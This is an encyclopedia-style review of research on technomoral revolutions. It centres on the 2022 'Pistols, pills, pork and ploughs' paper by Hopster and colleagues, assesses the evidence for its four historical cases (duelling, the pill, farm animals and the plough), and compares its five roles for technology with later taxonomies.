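# Technomoral revolutions: the "Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs" paper and related research by the Dutch ESDiT programme

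## Research on technology and moral change before 2022

A moral revolution is a radical change in the morality of a group or society. Philosophers' standard examples are the abolition of slavery and the move towards equal treatment of men and women, which both changed people's beliefs, feelings, practices and institutions. A technomoral revolution is one in which technology plays a noteworthy role. The term comes from nine philosophers, eight at Dutch universities and one at Denmark's National Center for Ethics. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), they asked whether technology can set off moral revolutions and whether its role in them follows any general pattern.

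Historians had long credited printing with a part in the Reformation, and the telescope and microscope with a part in scientific revolutions, but nobody had worked out technology's role in moral revolutions. Philosophers who wrote about moral revolutions mentioned technology only occasionally. Philosophers of technology had studied in detail how devices and morals shape each other, but had hardly touched radical change across a whole society. Hopster and colleagues wanted to connect the two literatures. They also had a practical motive, since people who know how technology has changed basic moral beliefs in the past may be better able to spot and avoid changes they do not want.

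### Moral revolutions

Most philosophers of moral revolution borrow from Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of assumptions and standards. When they repeatedly fail to solve some puzzles, they lose confidence in the paradigm and eventually replace it with a rival. K. P. Parsons applied the idea to morality in 1974, using the "women's revolution" in the nineteenth-century United States as the main example. The recent wave of work began with Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* in 2010.

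Appiah explains moral revolutions in terms of honour. They happen when members of a group, such as gentlemen or upper-class Chinese women, change their understanding of what earns them respect. Moral arguments against a practice may have little effect for a long time, until the practice stops being honourable and collapses. Appiah defines a revolution as "a large change in a small time", and the main examples, including the end of duelling in Britain and of foot-binding in China, all happened quickly.

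Robert Baker's *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019) follows Kuhn most closely. Baker defines a moral paradigm as a framework of shared standards that the members of a community internalise. In a moral revolution, an incompatible paradigm replaces the existing one, so that what was commendable becomes deplorable, or the reverse. The change is driven by dissidents, who encounter something the accepted morality handles badly and campaign to alter that morality. Baker's definition of a revolution includes this intention. He calls deliberate change within a paradigm "reform", and change that nobody campaigned for "drift", however large it is.

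Nigel Pleasants puts more weight on circumstances. In his account, moral change accumulates piecemeal and often slowly, but people who have been through it see the world differently afterwards, as when someone who saw a duck in an ambiguous drawing comes to see a rabbit. His best-known argument, about slavery, is that objections to an entrenched institution have little force while people cannot imagine managing without it. The objections gain force once there is a workable alternative that would not leave people much worse off, which in the case of slavery was wage labour. Of the three accounts, this one most obviously gives technology a role, because inventors can supply alternatives.

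Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues reviewed two decades of philosophical writing on the subject in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022), published in the journal *Analysis*. Nearly all the accounts they surveyed treat moral revolutions as changes in groups, and several require both attitudes and behaviour to change. All of them describe the change as radical or deep, though they rarely mean the same thing by this. Most add that the old and new moralities are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, but this too has different meanings. Appiah means that people look back and wonder what they could have been thinking, whereas Baker holds that the two sides use different concepts and different criteria for judging them. The first can happen without the second, since people can be baffled by their grandparents' conduct without having acquired any new moral concepts.

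On causes, the surveyed authors share one negative conclusion, that rational argument alone never brings a moral revolution about. Beyond that they divide:

| Question | Positions in the review by Klenk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Must a revolution be fast? | Appiah: yes. Baker: generations may pass between the idea and the change in behaviour. Pleasants: often slow. |
| Must someone intend it? | Baker: yes. Cecilie Eriksen: no, some revolutions are unintended. |
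| Is it different in kind from other moral change? | Baker and Pleasants: yes, it crosses from one paradigm to another. Kenneth Walden: only in degree. |
| Is it by definition an improvement? | Pleasants: revolution and progress are conceptually linked. Baker: no, and Nazi medical ethics may count as a revolution. |

Klenk and colleagues suggest that a revolution can develop slowly and still end in a sudden change in behaviour, in which case Appiah and Baker could both be right about speed. The disagreement over intention is harder to resolve and matters more for technology. If a revolution requires dissidents by definition, then a machine that transforms a society's morals without a campaign behind it has caused drift rather than a revolution. That definition would partly settle the question Hopster and colleagues wanted to ask before anyone examined a case.

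Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, make a related criticism using one of Baker's own examples. Women in nineteenth-century Britain demanded public latrines, which went against Victorian ideas of femininity. Baker's account focuses on women's advocacy groups and gives little attention to the invention and spread of the flushing toilet, which helped make the demand possible. Baker does discuss technology elsewhere, arguing for instance that stethoscopes and microscopes helped turn American opinion against abortion in the nineteenth century. But these remarks concern particular episodes, and Klenk and colleagues found little sustained work on technology's role in moral revolutions generally.

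*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* shares seven of its nine authors with that review, so the review is not independent evidence of the gap the paper was meant to fill. However, the review is based on a database search covering 2001 to 2021, and it names the exceptions it found.

Two doubts about theories of moral revolution also apply to any theory of technomoral revolutions. First, D. Palmer and M. Schagrin objected in 1978 that Kuhn's scheme does not transfer to morality, which has nothing like a scientific paradigm that breaks down under an anomaly. Pleasants replies that they looked for the paradigm among professional ethicists when they should have looked at the everyday moral practice of ordinary people. That is a fair answer if ordinary people share enough of a morality, but how much they share is an empirical question still in dispute. Second, Eriksen argues that moral revolutions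 have such varied causes that no small set of recurring dynamics will explain them. Eriksen also co-wrote the 2022 paper with eight others, and it concludes that the structure of technomoral revolutions is by no means uniform.

### Technomoral change

The second literature grew up in the Netherlands around Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher at Maastricht. It began as a practical effort to improve technology assessment, which tries to foresee the effects of new technologies while they can still be improved. In *Exploring techno-moral change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) argued that assessors should allow for the possibility that morality will have changed by the time a technology arrives. They developed their method through a case study of an obesity pill.

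*Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) starts from a distinction between technology's hard and soft impacts. A hard impact is a measurable, widely recognised harm with an identifiable cause, such as an exploding reactor. Soft impacts are changes in people's relationships, values, norms and aspirations. They include moral change and are easier to overlook than hard impacts.

The core of the theory is a cycle. Most of the time people follow moral routines without noticing them. When a technology makes possible something the routines don't cover, people have to think and argue about what they had taken for granted. Swierstra calls the routines "morality" and the arguing "ethics". The argument may produce new answers, which become routines in turn, or it may not end. One of Swierstra's examples is a capsule of artificial blood that a bride can use to simulate virginity on her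 wedding night, so that a woman who is no longer a virgin can keep the respect her community attaches to virginity. When the product reached the Middle East, a religious authority condemned it for encouraging illicit sex. People who support the norm now have to argue for it, whatever the outcome.

Swierstra thinks technology and morality influence each other, and compares them to a married couple who cannot divorce. Moral concerns about safety and sustainability shape what engineers build. Many ethicists resist the claim that technology also shapes morality, because they fear it leads to relativism. Swierstra denies that it leads to relativism in any serious sense, and recommends a "moral resilience" that is both robust and flexible. Julia Hermann later developed this idea.

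Nickel and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that disturbed routines explain why some technologies cause uproar. If people had simply adjusted to the contraceptive pill, as they do after moving from the country to the city, their routines would have changed without uproar. Conversely, a chip for selecting children's characteristics might cause an uproar before anyone had used it, and so before any routine had changed. A technology also does not always replace one routine with another. Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in display, gave rise to several ideas of privacy alongside the usual one of control over information, and groups with different ideas may have no common rules for settling a conflict.

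A defender of Swierstra's cycle could explain the case of the chip by saying that people foresee the threat to their routines. The imaginary world of the smooth pill is harder to explain. It is only a thought experiment, but quiet changes of habit are common, and the cycle offers no way to predict which changes will be quiet. Nickel and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is moral uncertainty, which means that people do not know which values apply or how to apply them.

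This work builds on the idea of technological mediation, which holds that technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it, often in ways their makers did not expect. Bruno Latour and Don Ihde gave philosophers the tools for this approach in the early 1990s. For example, when the bicycle design familiar today replaced the high-wheeler, with its enormous front wheel, it changed who rode and where they could go, which challenged traditional gender roles and ideas about proper conduct.

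The related notion of an affordance makes this more exact. An affordance is a relation between an object and a user that makes certain actions likely for that user in given circumstances. It depends on the object's physical properties and on the user, including what they own and have learned to do. A high-wheeler can therefore be a means of travel for a practised rider but of very little use to a beginner.

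Two habits kept these researchers from studying moral revolutions. They drew most of their cases from biomedicine, understandably, since innovation there is fast and directly affects health and human enhancement. Even Nickel and colleagues, despite their criticisms, chose the home pregnancy test, the pill and brain death. The researchers also usually started with one ordinary device and traced its effects on daily life. People who work this way learn a lot about the device but are unlikely to reach subjects like the end of duelling or the origins of gender roles.

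### The research programme and the 2022 paper

The attempt to combine the two literatures came out of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year Dutch research programme. The Dutch education ministry awarded it €17.9 million in 2019, according to *Major grant for research into ethically responsible innovations*, a report in Cursor, Eindhoven's university news site. It was the first philosophy project funded by the ministry's Gravitation scheme. The members are the University of Twente, Delft University of Technology, Eindhoven University of Technology, Utrecht University, Wageningen University & Research, Leiden University and the university medical centre in Utrecht. Matching funds from these institutions bring the budget to €27 million.

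The ESDiT programme began in January 2020 and runs until December 2029. In 2024, an AcademicTransfer advertisement for a research programme manager listed four research lines and over 100 researchers. By April 2026, an Eindhoven University of Technology advertisement for a postdoc in ethics of technology listed nine lines and over 130 people. ESDiT was still hiring then, in part for new work on methods of ethical assessment. With its partner centre 4TU.Ethics, it scheduled a conference, *Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*, for November 2026 in Wageningen.

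"Disruptive" has a wider meaning here than in business schools, where Clayton Christensen popularised the word for products that start in a fringe market and eventually overturn the main one. *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster 2021) defines them as technologies that play a major role in unsettling social relations, institutions, values or basic concepts. The mechanical ventilator is an example, because it challenged the distinction between being dead and being alive. In the University of Twente's announcement of the grant, Philip Brey, the programme's leader, concluded from such cases that philosophers must update their basic concepts and values before using them to study technology. A study of how technology changed moral outlooks in the past fits that plan.

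*Inquiry* received the paper by Hopster and colleagues on 11 October 2021, accepted it on 9 June 2022 and published it online on 8 July 2022. It did not appear in a printed volume until 2025, in volume 68, so some references give that year.

"Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs" defines technomoral revolutions as radical "group- or society-level change in morally significant practices" in which technology plays a noteworthy role. The paper calls this definition minimal and intends it to be neutral between the accounts of Appiah, Baker and Pleasants. The change must leave a society's moral outlook decidedly different from the one before, which is difficult to show for the plough, but it need not be fast or involve dissidents. The phrase "morally significant practices" also avoids the need to say what makes a practice moral in some purer sense.

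The definition also does not say that the change is for the better. Hopster and colleagues expect readers to see progress in some of their cases and decline in others, and they take no position on which is which. This keeps the discussion manageable and avoids a bias that Klenk and colleagues suspect in the earlier literature, where nearly all the examples are changes that the writers welcome. Hopster and colleagues admit in a note that some value judgement remains, because someone still has to decide which moral changes are significant.

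They also reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its culture and norms, or its members' beliefs and behaviour. In their explanations, technology is one factor among many. It may drive a change, merely enable or trigger it, or help it reach a tipping point, and any of these roles counts as "noteworthy". Because "noteworthy" has no lower limit, and almost any large social change since the first farmers has involved some technology, the definition by itself excludes very little. Each case therefore depends on showing what the technology did.

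Hopster and colleagues reverse the usual order of work on technomoral change by starting with a large moral shift and looking back for technology's role in it. They concentrate on how technology shapes morality and mostly set aside the opposite influence. They claim no new historical findings and rely on historians and economists for the facts. Their four cases are the end of duelling, the sexual revolution, changing attitudes to farm animals, and the effect of the plough on gender norms. They chose cases in which technology initially seemed to matter, so the cases can show how technology contributes to moral revolutions but not how often it does.

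## The four cases in the 2022 paper and the evidence for them

### Pistols and the end of duelling

Gentlemen in early modern Britain fought duels to defend their reputations, and a man who refused a challenge risked being thought a coward. By the middle of the nineteenth century the custom had died out. Appiah's explanation is that duelling stopped being honourable, partly because businessmen and tradesmen had taken it up. Hopster and colleagues add the pistol to this account. While duellists fought with swords, few middle-class men could join in, because few people outside the aristocracy owned a sword or had learned to fence. Over the eighteenth century duellists switched to pistols, which were easier to get and took less practice. Middle-class men could now duel, so duelling no longer marked a man as a gentleman, and people came to see it as vulgar or comical.

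Much of the detail comes from Shoemaker, a historian who rejects the explanation. *The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker 2002) is a study of surviving accounts of duels fought in and around London between 1660 and 1800. Corfield, in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, credits Shoemaker with identifying 236 London duels, but gives the period as 1660 to 1830. The accounts support the claim about skill. Joseph Brice, challenged in a coffeehouse, answered that he neither wore a sword nor knew how to use one, and fought with pistols instead. But the accounts offer little support for the claim about class. In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, the great majority of duellists still came from the nobility, the gentry and the military. The middle-class share had grown since the late seventeenth century but was small, and Shoemaker found no sign that the few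 merchants and bankers who duelled had changed the custom. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge this in a note but keep their explanation, pointing to the growth in the middle-class share.

Shoemaker offers a cultural explanation instead. Gentlemen increasingly had to control their anger and consider other people's feelings, and many came to treat honour as a matter of conscience. Those who still wanted public vindication could write to the newspapers or go to court. Duellists also adopted rules that made fights less deadly. More than a fifth of the men in the sampled sword duels died, and the death rate in pistol duels was about a third of that. Hopster and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the inaccuracy of early pistols. Shoemaker argues that pistols soon became accurate, and that duellists held back from using them to full effect. They thought it bad form to take aim, avoided sights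 and rifled barrels, and in 72 of 78 duels fired no more than two shots each.

Shoemaker also argues that the softening began before the pistol arrived, which would count against any technological explanation. The evidence for this is thin. In the sampled sword duels, five of 18 men died in the first quarter of the eighteenth century and four of 22 died later, so the difference is only one or two deaths.

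A bigger limitation is that the data stop in 1800, about half a century before duelling ended in England. Middle-class men might have taken it up in large numbers after that. *Killing with Courtesy* (2008), a study of English duellists from 1785 to 1845, gives little sign of this, at least among lawyers. They took part in five duels between 1790 and 1794, but only seven that can be firmly documented between 1800 and 1840. The same study quotes the historians Donna Andrew and James Kelly, who think the middle class helped to end duelling by despising it. If they are right, whether middle-class men could handle a pistol made no difference to the end of duelling.

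A weaker version of the pistol story may still be true. In 1786 and again in 1791, *The Times* ran the same tale of two tailors duelling in Hyde Park, and *Killing with Courtesy* treats the tailor as a stock comic duellist. Such ridicule could have damaged the duel's reputation even if few real tailors fought, though the joke works better with a weapon a tailor might plausibly use.

The end of duelling fits the paper's definition of a moral revolution reasonably well, although it directly affected only a small class of men. Pistols clearly changed how those men fought, but it is much less certain that they helped to end duelling. They may even have prolonged it, since Shoemaker suspects that the fall in deaths helped the practice to flourish.

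### The pill and the sexual revolution

Under the older sexual morality of Western countries, sex belonged within marriage and was closely tied to having children, and people expected women especially to be chaste and modest. Hopster and colleagues argue that contraceptives enabled a different morality by separating sex from reproduction. Unmarried couples could have sex with little risk of pregnancy. The separation also weakened the argument that homosexuality is wrong because sex is legitimate only if it could produce a child.

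Activists helped to create the pill. Margaret Sanger started the American Birth Control League, later Planned Parenthood, in 1921. In the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded the hormone research that led to the pill, which went on sale in the early 1960s. The case therefore meets even Baker's requirement that dissidents set out to change the accepted morality. The activists' involvement also makes the pill's own contribution harder to judge, because a movement able to pay for a new drug might have changed a good deal without it.

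In the early 1970s, 29% of Americans called premarital sex "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s 55% did. The number of people using contraception worldwide, including condoms and sterilisation, rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. But neither figure isolates the effect of the pill. The survey series begins a decade after the pill appeared and covers about forty years in which women also entered paid work in large numbers and Western societies became more individualistic. People were already talking about a sexual revolution in the 1920s, although scholars partly attribute that one to earlier contraceptives.

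Economists have tried to isolate the pill's effect by comparing American states that gave young unmarried women legal access to it at different times. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Power of the Pill* (2002), found that access led women to marry later and helped more of them enter professions such as law and medicine. Martha Bailey, in *More Power to the Pill* (2006), found that it reduced early births and increased paid work. Caitlin Myers challenged these results in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). Many states had liberalised abortion at around the same time as they widened access to the pill. When Myers separated the effects of the two changes, she found that access to abortion accounted for the delays in marriage and motherhood, and that access to the pill had little detectable effect on either.

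This weakens Hopster and colleagues' argument less than it might seem, since their claim is about sex, not careers or family size. Myers concluded from trends in sexual behaviour that the pill did fuel the sexual revolution. But such trends are weaker evidence than comparisons between states, and all three studies mainly measured what women did, which is only part of a change in morality. Even so, the pill fits the definition best of the four cases. The change was radical and reached most of society, and it is hard to see how casual sex could have become so widely acceptable without some kind of reliable contraception, though the evidence for the pill in particular is weaker than the evidence for contraceptives in general.

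### Meat and the moral status of animals

Hopster and colleagues present their third case, the changing moral status of animals, as a revolution arguably still in the making. In 1637 Descartes described animals as automata. Since then people in the West have come to accept that animals feel pain, and since the 1960s and 1970s activists have argued that animals have rights. In a 2015 American survey, nearly a third of respondents said that animals should have the same rights as people. The European Union strictly regulates animal experiments, and in 2021 Britain adopted a bill recognising that vertebrates are sentient. Hopster and colleagues also mention the 182 member states of the World Organisation for Animal Health, but this is poor evidence of moral change, since governments founded that body in the 1920s to control livestock disease.

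Over the same decades, meat production and consumption in Europe and North America rose steadily. Technology contributed to both trends. Vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines made it possible to keep animals in factory farms, where the public does not see them. Activists then used hidden cameras, smartphones and social media to show people what happened there.

Following Pleasants's argument about slavery and wage labour, Hopster and colleagues suggest that objections to factory farming will gain force once people have an alternative that requires little sacrifice. Vegetarian diets have long been available, but many meat-eaters find their taste and texture unsatisfying. Meat grown from animal cells, known as cultivated or in vitro meat, might remove that obstacle. People who no longer depended on factory farms could then come to see the suffering there as something that should end.

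That argument has two weak points. The first is that the alternative has to reach the shops, and legislators can block it more easily than they could have outlawed wage labour to protect slavery. Singapore approved the first sale of cultivated meat in 2020, and American regulators cleared chicken from two companies in 2023, which was initially served in a few restaurants. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, and Texas imposed a two-year ban in 2025.

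The other weak point is the step from changing what people eat to changing how they think about animals. The case study supports this step by analogy with slavery and includes no data on whether people who switch to substitutes then care more about animals. Somebody who buys cultivated pork because it is cheap may never think about pigs. The change in diet would still matter under the paper's definition, which concerns morally significant practices, but it would not be the change in moral perception that the case study describes.

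By that same definition, the revolution has not happened yet. Attitudes and some laws have changed, but the practice that most affects farm animals has expanded. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the situation "Janus-faced" and declining to make firm predictions.

### The plough and gender norms

The fourth case has by far the best quantitative evidence. The case goes back to the economist Ester Boserup, who argued in 1970 that a society's traditional way of farming shaped its ideas about women. People who farm with hoes and digging sticks tend to share the work fairly evenly between the sexes. Ploughing takes considerable upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and is hard to combine with minding small children. So men worked in the fields while women worked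 at home, and people came to believe that women belonged at home, a belief that persisted after they stopped farming this way.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this idea. They matched ethnographic records of which groups had used the plough before industrialisation to the languages people speak today, to estimate the share of each country's citizens whose ancestors had used it. They compared countries on three measures of women's activity outside the home, controlling for the suitability of ancestral land for farming, tropical climate, large domesticated animals, past political and economic development, and present-day income. The table gives the differences associated with an increase of one standard deviation (about 47 percentage points) in plough ancestry.

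| Outcome | Difference | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force, 2000 | 5.85 points lower | 11.4% |
| Firms with a female owner, 2003–2010 | 7.19 points lower | 20% |
| Parliamentary seats held by women, 2000 | 2.28 points lower | 19% |

The result for women in parliament depends on the controls. Without them, the relationship is slightly positive and not statistically significant, because countries with a plough tradition tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women. Plough ancestry is a modest factor in women's labour force participation, accounting for about 6% of the variation between countries.

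Because countries differ in many ways, Alesina and colleagues also compared people within the same country. In the World Values Survey, people living in districts with more plough ancestry held less equal views about women than others in their country, but women there were no less likely to work. Alesina and colleagues suspected that district was too crude a guide to ancestry, so they also used censuses from eight countries that recorded ethnicity, covering about 4.5 million women. Women from plough-using groups were four percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district, although there was no clear effect in Mongolia or the Philippines.

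The causation could also run the other way, if societies that already confined women to the home were more likely to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences plough use but should have no other route to gender norms. The plough is much more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for sorghum and millet, so they predicted each group's plough use from how well its land suited each set of cereals. They then related only this predicted part of plough use to gender roles today. The results agreed with their other estimates. The method fails if land suited to wheat affected women's position in some other way. They controlled for rainfall, temperature, soil depth and slope, but no test can exclude every such route.

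Finally, they studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grow up under the same institutions but inherit different traditions. Those with plough-using ancestors held less equal views about gender roles, and the women among them were less likely to work. This suggests that families pass the norms on, since these children did not grow up under the laws and labour markets of their parents' home countries.

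Later researchers have mostly confirmed the comparison between countries. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), listed in FORRT's replication record *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, used machine learning and found an even larger effect on women's participation. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that plough ancestry had no significant effect on men's participation, as one would expect if the plough affects gender roles and not employment in general. The result also held when Vu accounted for similarities between neighbouring countries.

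That last check matters because such resemblance is a standard worry in this type of research. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) examines the plough paper alongside other studies that trace present-day attitudes to distant history. The abridged version, *Persistence*, concludes that spurious correlations are hard to rule out. It estimates that future causal studies in this field will typically find effects of about 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of historical exposure. The plough estimate for women's labour force participation is 0.38, so if that forecast is right, the true figure is probably smaller.

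The immigrant results are less secure. Vu reran them allowing for how unstable the climate had been for each group's ancestors, on the theory that people keep traditions longer when conditions change little between generations, and the estimated effect of the plough became much less precise. Using a broader survey, Vu found evidence that the plough's influence is weaker among people whose ancestors lived with an unstable climate.

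Even if the plough did have this effect, Hopster and colleagues hesitate to call it a revolution, because that would require a change from earlier norms, and nobody knows what gender norms were like before the plough. The first ploughing societies may have developed from fairly egalitarian hunter-gatherers or from herders who already treated women as inferior. The data do show that societies with the plough ended up with less equal norms than otherwise similar societies without it, which Hopster and colleagues call a "paradigm divergence". This more cautious description is sensible, but it means that the case with the strongest evidence about technology does not clearly meet the paper's definition.

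### The choice of cases

Hopster and colleagues wanted a varied set of cases, and they explain why they picked each one. Appiah had already classed the end of duelling as a moral revolution but had neglected the weapons. The pill was a familiar example in the literature on moral change. They chose farm animals to look ahead and the plough to look far back.

Cases chosen because technology seemed to matter cannot show how often technology contributes to moral revolutions. To find that out, researchers would have to list moral revolutions without considering technology, then check whether it played a part in each. The list would include the end of foot-binding, another of Appiah's examples, whether or not any device contributed to it. Researchers would also need to study technologies that spread widely but left morality much the same, because accounts of moral revolutions leave these out.

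Of the four case studies, only the one on the plough systematically compares societies with and without the technology. This matters for the case of duelling, which continued into the twentieth century in France, Germany and Italy, where men could get pistols too. The pistol therefore cannot by itself explain why the British stopped duelling.

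## Five roles for technology, and the accounts that followed

Hopster and colleagues used their four cases to identify five roles that technology can play when a society's morality changes. It can change what people can do, change the disadvantages of their options, unsettle established norms, or help new norms last. People can also use it as an instrument in a fight over morality. Hopster and colleagues did not think the list was complete, and they left later researchers to determine how strong each influence is.

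### What each role involves

An action space is the set of actions open to someone at the time of a decision. It depends on what the person's circumstances allow and on which opportunities they notice and feel able to use. Technology can transform an action space in either way. Pistols, for example, gave men who could not fence a way to fight a duel. Hopster and colleagues think a technomoral revolution can result when the action spaces of large groups change drastically and the actions matter morally.

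Technology can also alter payoff structures, meaning what people stand to gain or lose from each available option, including anything they value, such as honour or the welfare of animals. The plough changed what people gained and lost by preparing the soil, and did so differently for men and women. People may rethink a habit when its risks become intolerable, or when an alternative that used to be far too expensive becomes affordable.

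Technology can also destabilise entrenched norms. According to the paper, pistols destabilised duelling by opening it to middle-class men. Once the duel had lost its value to aristocrats, it was also less valuable to the newcomers, who had hoped to gain honour from it. It also lost the protection it had enjoyed as an aristocratic custom. Destabilisation does not always lead to a revolution, because people may lose confidence in the old norms without settling on new ones.

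The idea that technology generates moral niches comes from evolutionary biology. Animals alter their surroundings, for instance by building nests, and so alter the conditions in which they evolve. A technomoral niche is an environment, partly made of technology, in which some moral norms are more likely than others to arise and persist. Where people farmed with ploughs, communities got more food if men ploughed and women worked at home, so norms that favoured this division were more likely to survive and spread. Children then reinforced these norms by copying adults who resembled them, and toolmakers did so by designing for the people who already used the tools. Ploughing societies also tended to adopt dowries, payments from the bride's parents to the groom's family, which strengthened the preference for sons.

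Finally, technology can serve as an instrument of empowerment and repression. This role depends on what people intend. Dissidents use technology to change the accepted morality, as Sanger did by supporting research on the pill. Defenders of that morality use technology to protect it, and after a successful revolution others may use it to try to restore the old order. Opponents may even use the same device, such as the cameras that the farming industry uses to police its farms and activists use to film inside them.

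### Changed behaviour and changed beliefs

Moral payoffs are a special case of the payoff role. Sometimes members of a group already think a practice is wrong, or at least not ideal, but would have to give up too much to act differently. A technology that reduces that sacrifice lets them act on their beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that meat is worth 10 to a diner, but a moral objection to the animal's suffering reduces that by 4, to 6. If the diner has no moral objection to a substitute, they will prefer meat to a substitute worth 5, but prefer a substitute worth 8 to meat. The diner then stops eating meat because the substitute has improved, while their moral objection to meat is no stronger than before.

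A change in moral belief would change the 4, which stands for the diner's moral objection to eating meat. If it rose to 7, meat would be worth only 3 on balance, and the diner would choose even the poor substitute over it. The difference would show if the good substitute disappeared from the shops. A diner whose objection was still 4 would go back to meat, while one whose objection had risen to 7 would eat the poor substitute.

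Hopster and colleagues explain how the change in behaviour might lead to the change in belief. People who depend on a practice may never ask whether it is wrong. If they do ask, their interests can affect which evidence they consider and how they weigh it, and they may regard the practice as natural or inevitable. An attractive alternative weakens these pressures, so people can notice a harm they used to overlook. In the example, the diner's moral cost was low partly because the diner wanted to keep eating meat, and it rises once there is something else to eat. Hopster and colleagues think such a change could happen fairly quickly, especially if activists publicise the alternative while pressing the moral argument.

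They support the first half of this explanation with psychological research on loss aversion and status quo bias. But research on why people defend a practice does not show that their moral concern grows when they no longer need to defend it. Changed incentives might even weaken moral dispositions. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a population that contains both selfish people and people who cooperate if others do. Both can adopt AI with built-in moral constraints. In the model, this AI at first improves conduct by helping to sustain cooperation, but it also gives selfish people a material advantage. They become a larger share of the population, and support for the constrained AI falls. The outcome is better if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained.

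### Overlaps in the list and a missing role

Hopster and colleagues present the five roles side by side without asking whether they are all the same kind of thing, and they seem not to be. The pistol opened duelling to new people, which lowered its value to those who already practised it and so undermined the norm. The destabilised norm was entirely the result of changes in action spaces and payoffs. The plough's niche also began with changed payoffs, in this case for dividing work between the sexes.

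The idea of a niche is still useful because payoffs alone cannot explain why a norm might survive after people stop ploughing. The division then loses its original advantage, but the institutions and habits that have formed around the norm may sustain it. Destabilisation and niches are therefore best understood as describing what happens to norms over time, while action spaces and payoffs describe how a technology influences people's choices. Empowerment and repression concern who uses the technology and why.

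The evidence for moral payoffs is also thinner than the list suggests. Hopster and colleagues illustrate altered payoffs with the lower death rate in pistol duels, but elsewhere in the paper they say that pistols did not help end duelling by changing its death rate or other drawbacks. Their main example is meat, where the change has not happened yet. The nearest completed case is Pleasants's account of slavery, where the alternative was wage labour, an economic arrangement rather than a device.

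The paper's abstract names two general patterns: technology can stabilise or destabilise moral systems, and it can make morally important things visible or invisible. Visibility comes up in the discussion of factory farms but is not one of the five roles, and the paper does not explain why. It could perhaps come under action spaces, which depend partly on what people perceive, or under payoffs, since the paper allows for imagined ones. The cameras appear under empowerment and repression, but that role covers only deliberate uses, and industrial farming would keep animals out of sight even if no farmer meant it to. Visibility deserves separate treatment because it can change moral beliefs directly. A better meat substitute leaves the diner's moral cost at 4, whereas film from a slaughterhouse might raise it.

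### Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, gave perception a category of its own. They identified six main mechanisms, in three domains, by which technology changes what people believe to be good or right and how they act on those beliefs. Like Hopster and colleagues, they concentrated on technology's influence on morality and made no judgement about moral truth. The last column of the table compares the six mechanisms with the 2022 paper, a comparison that Danaher and Sætra do not make themselves.

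| Domain | What technology changes | Example | Nearest role in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The options people have | Ventilators can preserve organs after the brain stops working | Action spaces |
| Decisions | The costs of deciding one way or another | Contraception reduces the risk of pregnancy | Payoff structures |
| Relationships | Whom or what people can relate to | The internet connects distant people; robots may become companions | Action spaces, in part |
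| Relationships | What people expect of one another | Email and mobile phones create pressure to reply quickly | None |
| Relationships | The balance of power | Governments can record citizens, and citizens can record the police | Empowerment and repression |
| Perception | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound shows the foetus as a separate being | None, though the abstract mentions visibility |

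The biggest addition is the domain of relationships. Household technology shows why it matters. Some scholars argue that washing machines and ready meals freed women to have careers, which people then began to expect of them. Others reply that people began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Danaher and Sætra take no side, because in both accounts technology changed what members of a household expected of each other. The example also shows that the taxonomy can help identify where to look for change but cannot predict its direction.

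Danaher and Sætra acknowledge that the six mechanisms overlap too. Expectations within a relationship change partly because options and costs have changed, but the two authors list changes in relationships separately because relationships are so central to moral life. They also point out that a new option or a lower cost has no moral effect unless people notice it, so every mechanism depends on some change in perception.

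Even options and costs are hard to separate. Hopster and colleagues use contraception as an example of a changed action space, while Danaher and Sætra use it as an example of changed costs, citing estimates that it cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. Both descriptions are reasonable, because contraception made an existing option, sex outside marriage, less risky and also created a new one, sex with little risk of pregnancy.

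The taxonomy has no category for destabilised norms or for niches, which makes sense if these are results rather than roles. Danaher and Sætra treat longer chains of events as second-order effects. Their example comes from Marina Adshade, who argues that contraception made sex before marriage acceptable, but some of the people who then had it used no contraception or found that it failed. More children were born to unmarried parents, and the stigma around such births faded. The example leaves out legal abortion, which is a serious omission because economists have found it hard to separate the effects of abortion from those of the pill.

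Other researchers have begun to use the taxonomy to look ahead. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), on experiments that study people's reactions to speculative technologies, calls it "precise and generative" and recommends it as a basis for designing scenarios. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), Ranisch and Salloch apply the taxonomy's three domains to agentic AI, which hospitals have barely started to test.

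### Concepts between technology and morality

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) accepted the taxonomy but argued that it leaves out a step. They held that when people face new options, they need concepts to decide what kind of situation they are in before they can tell which moral rules apply.

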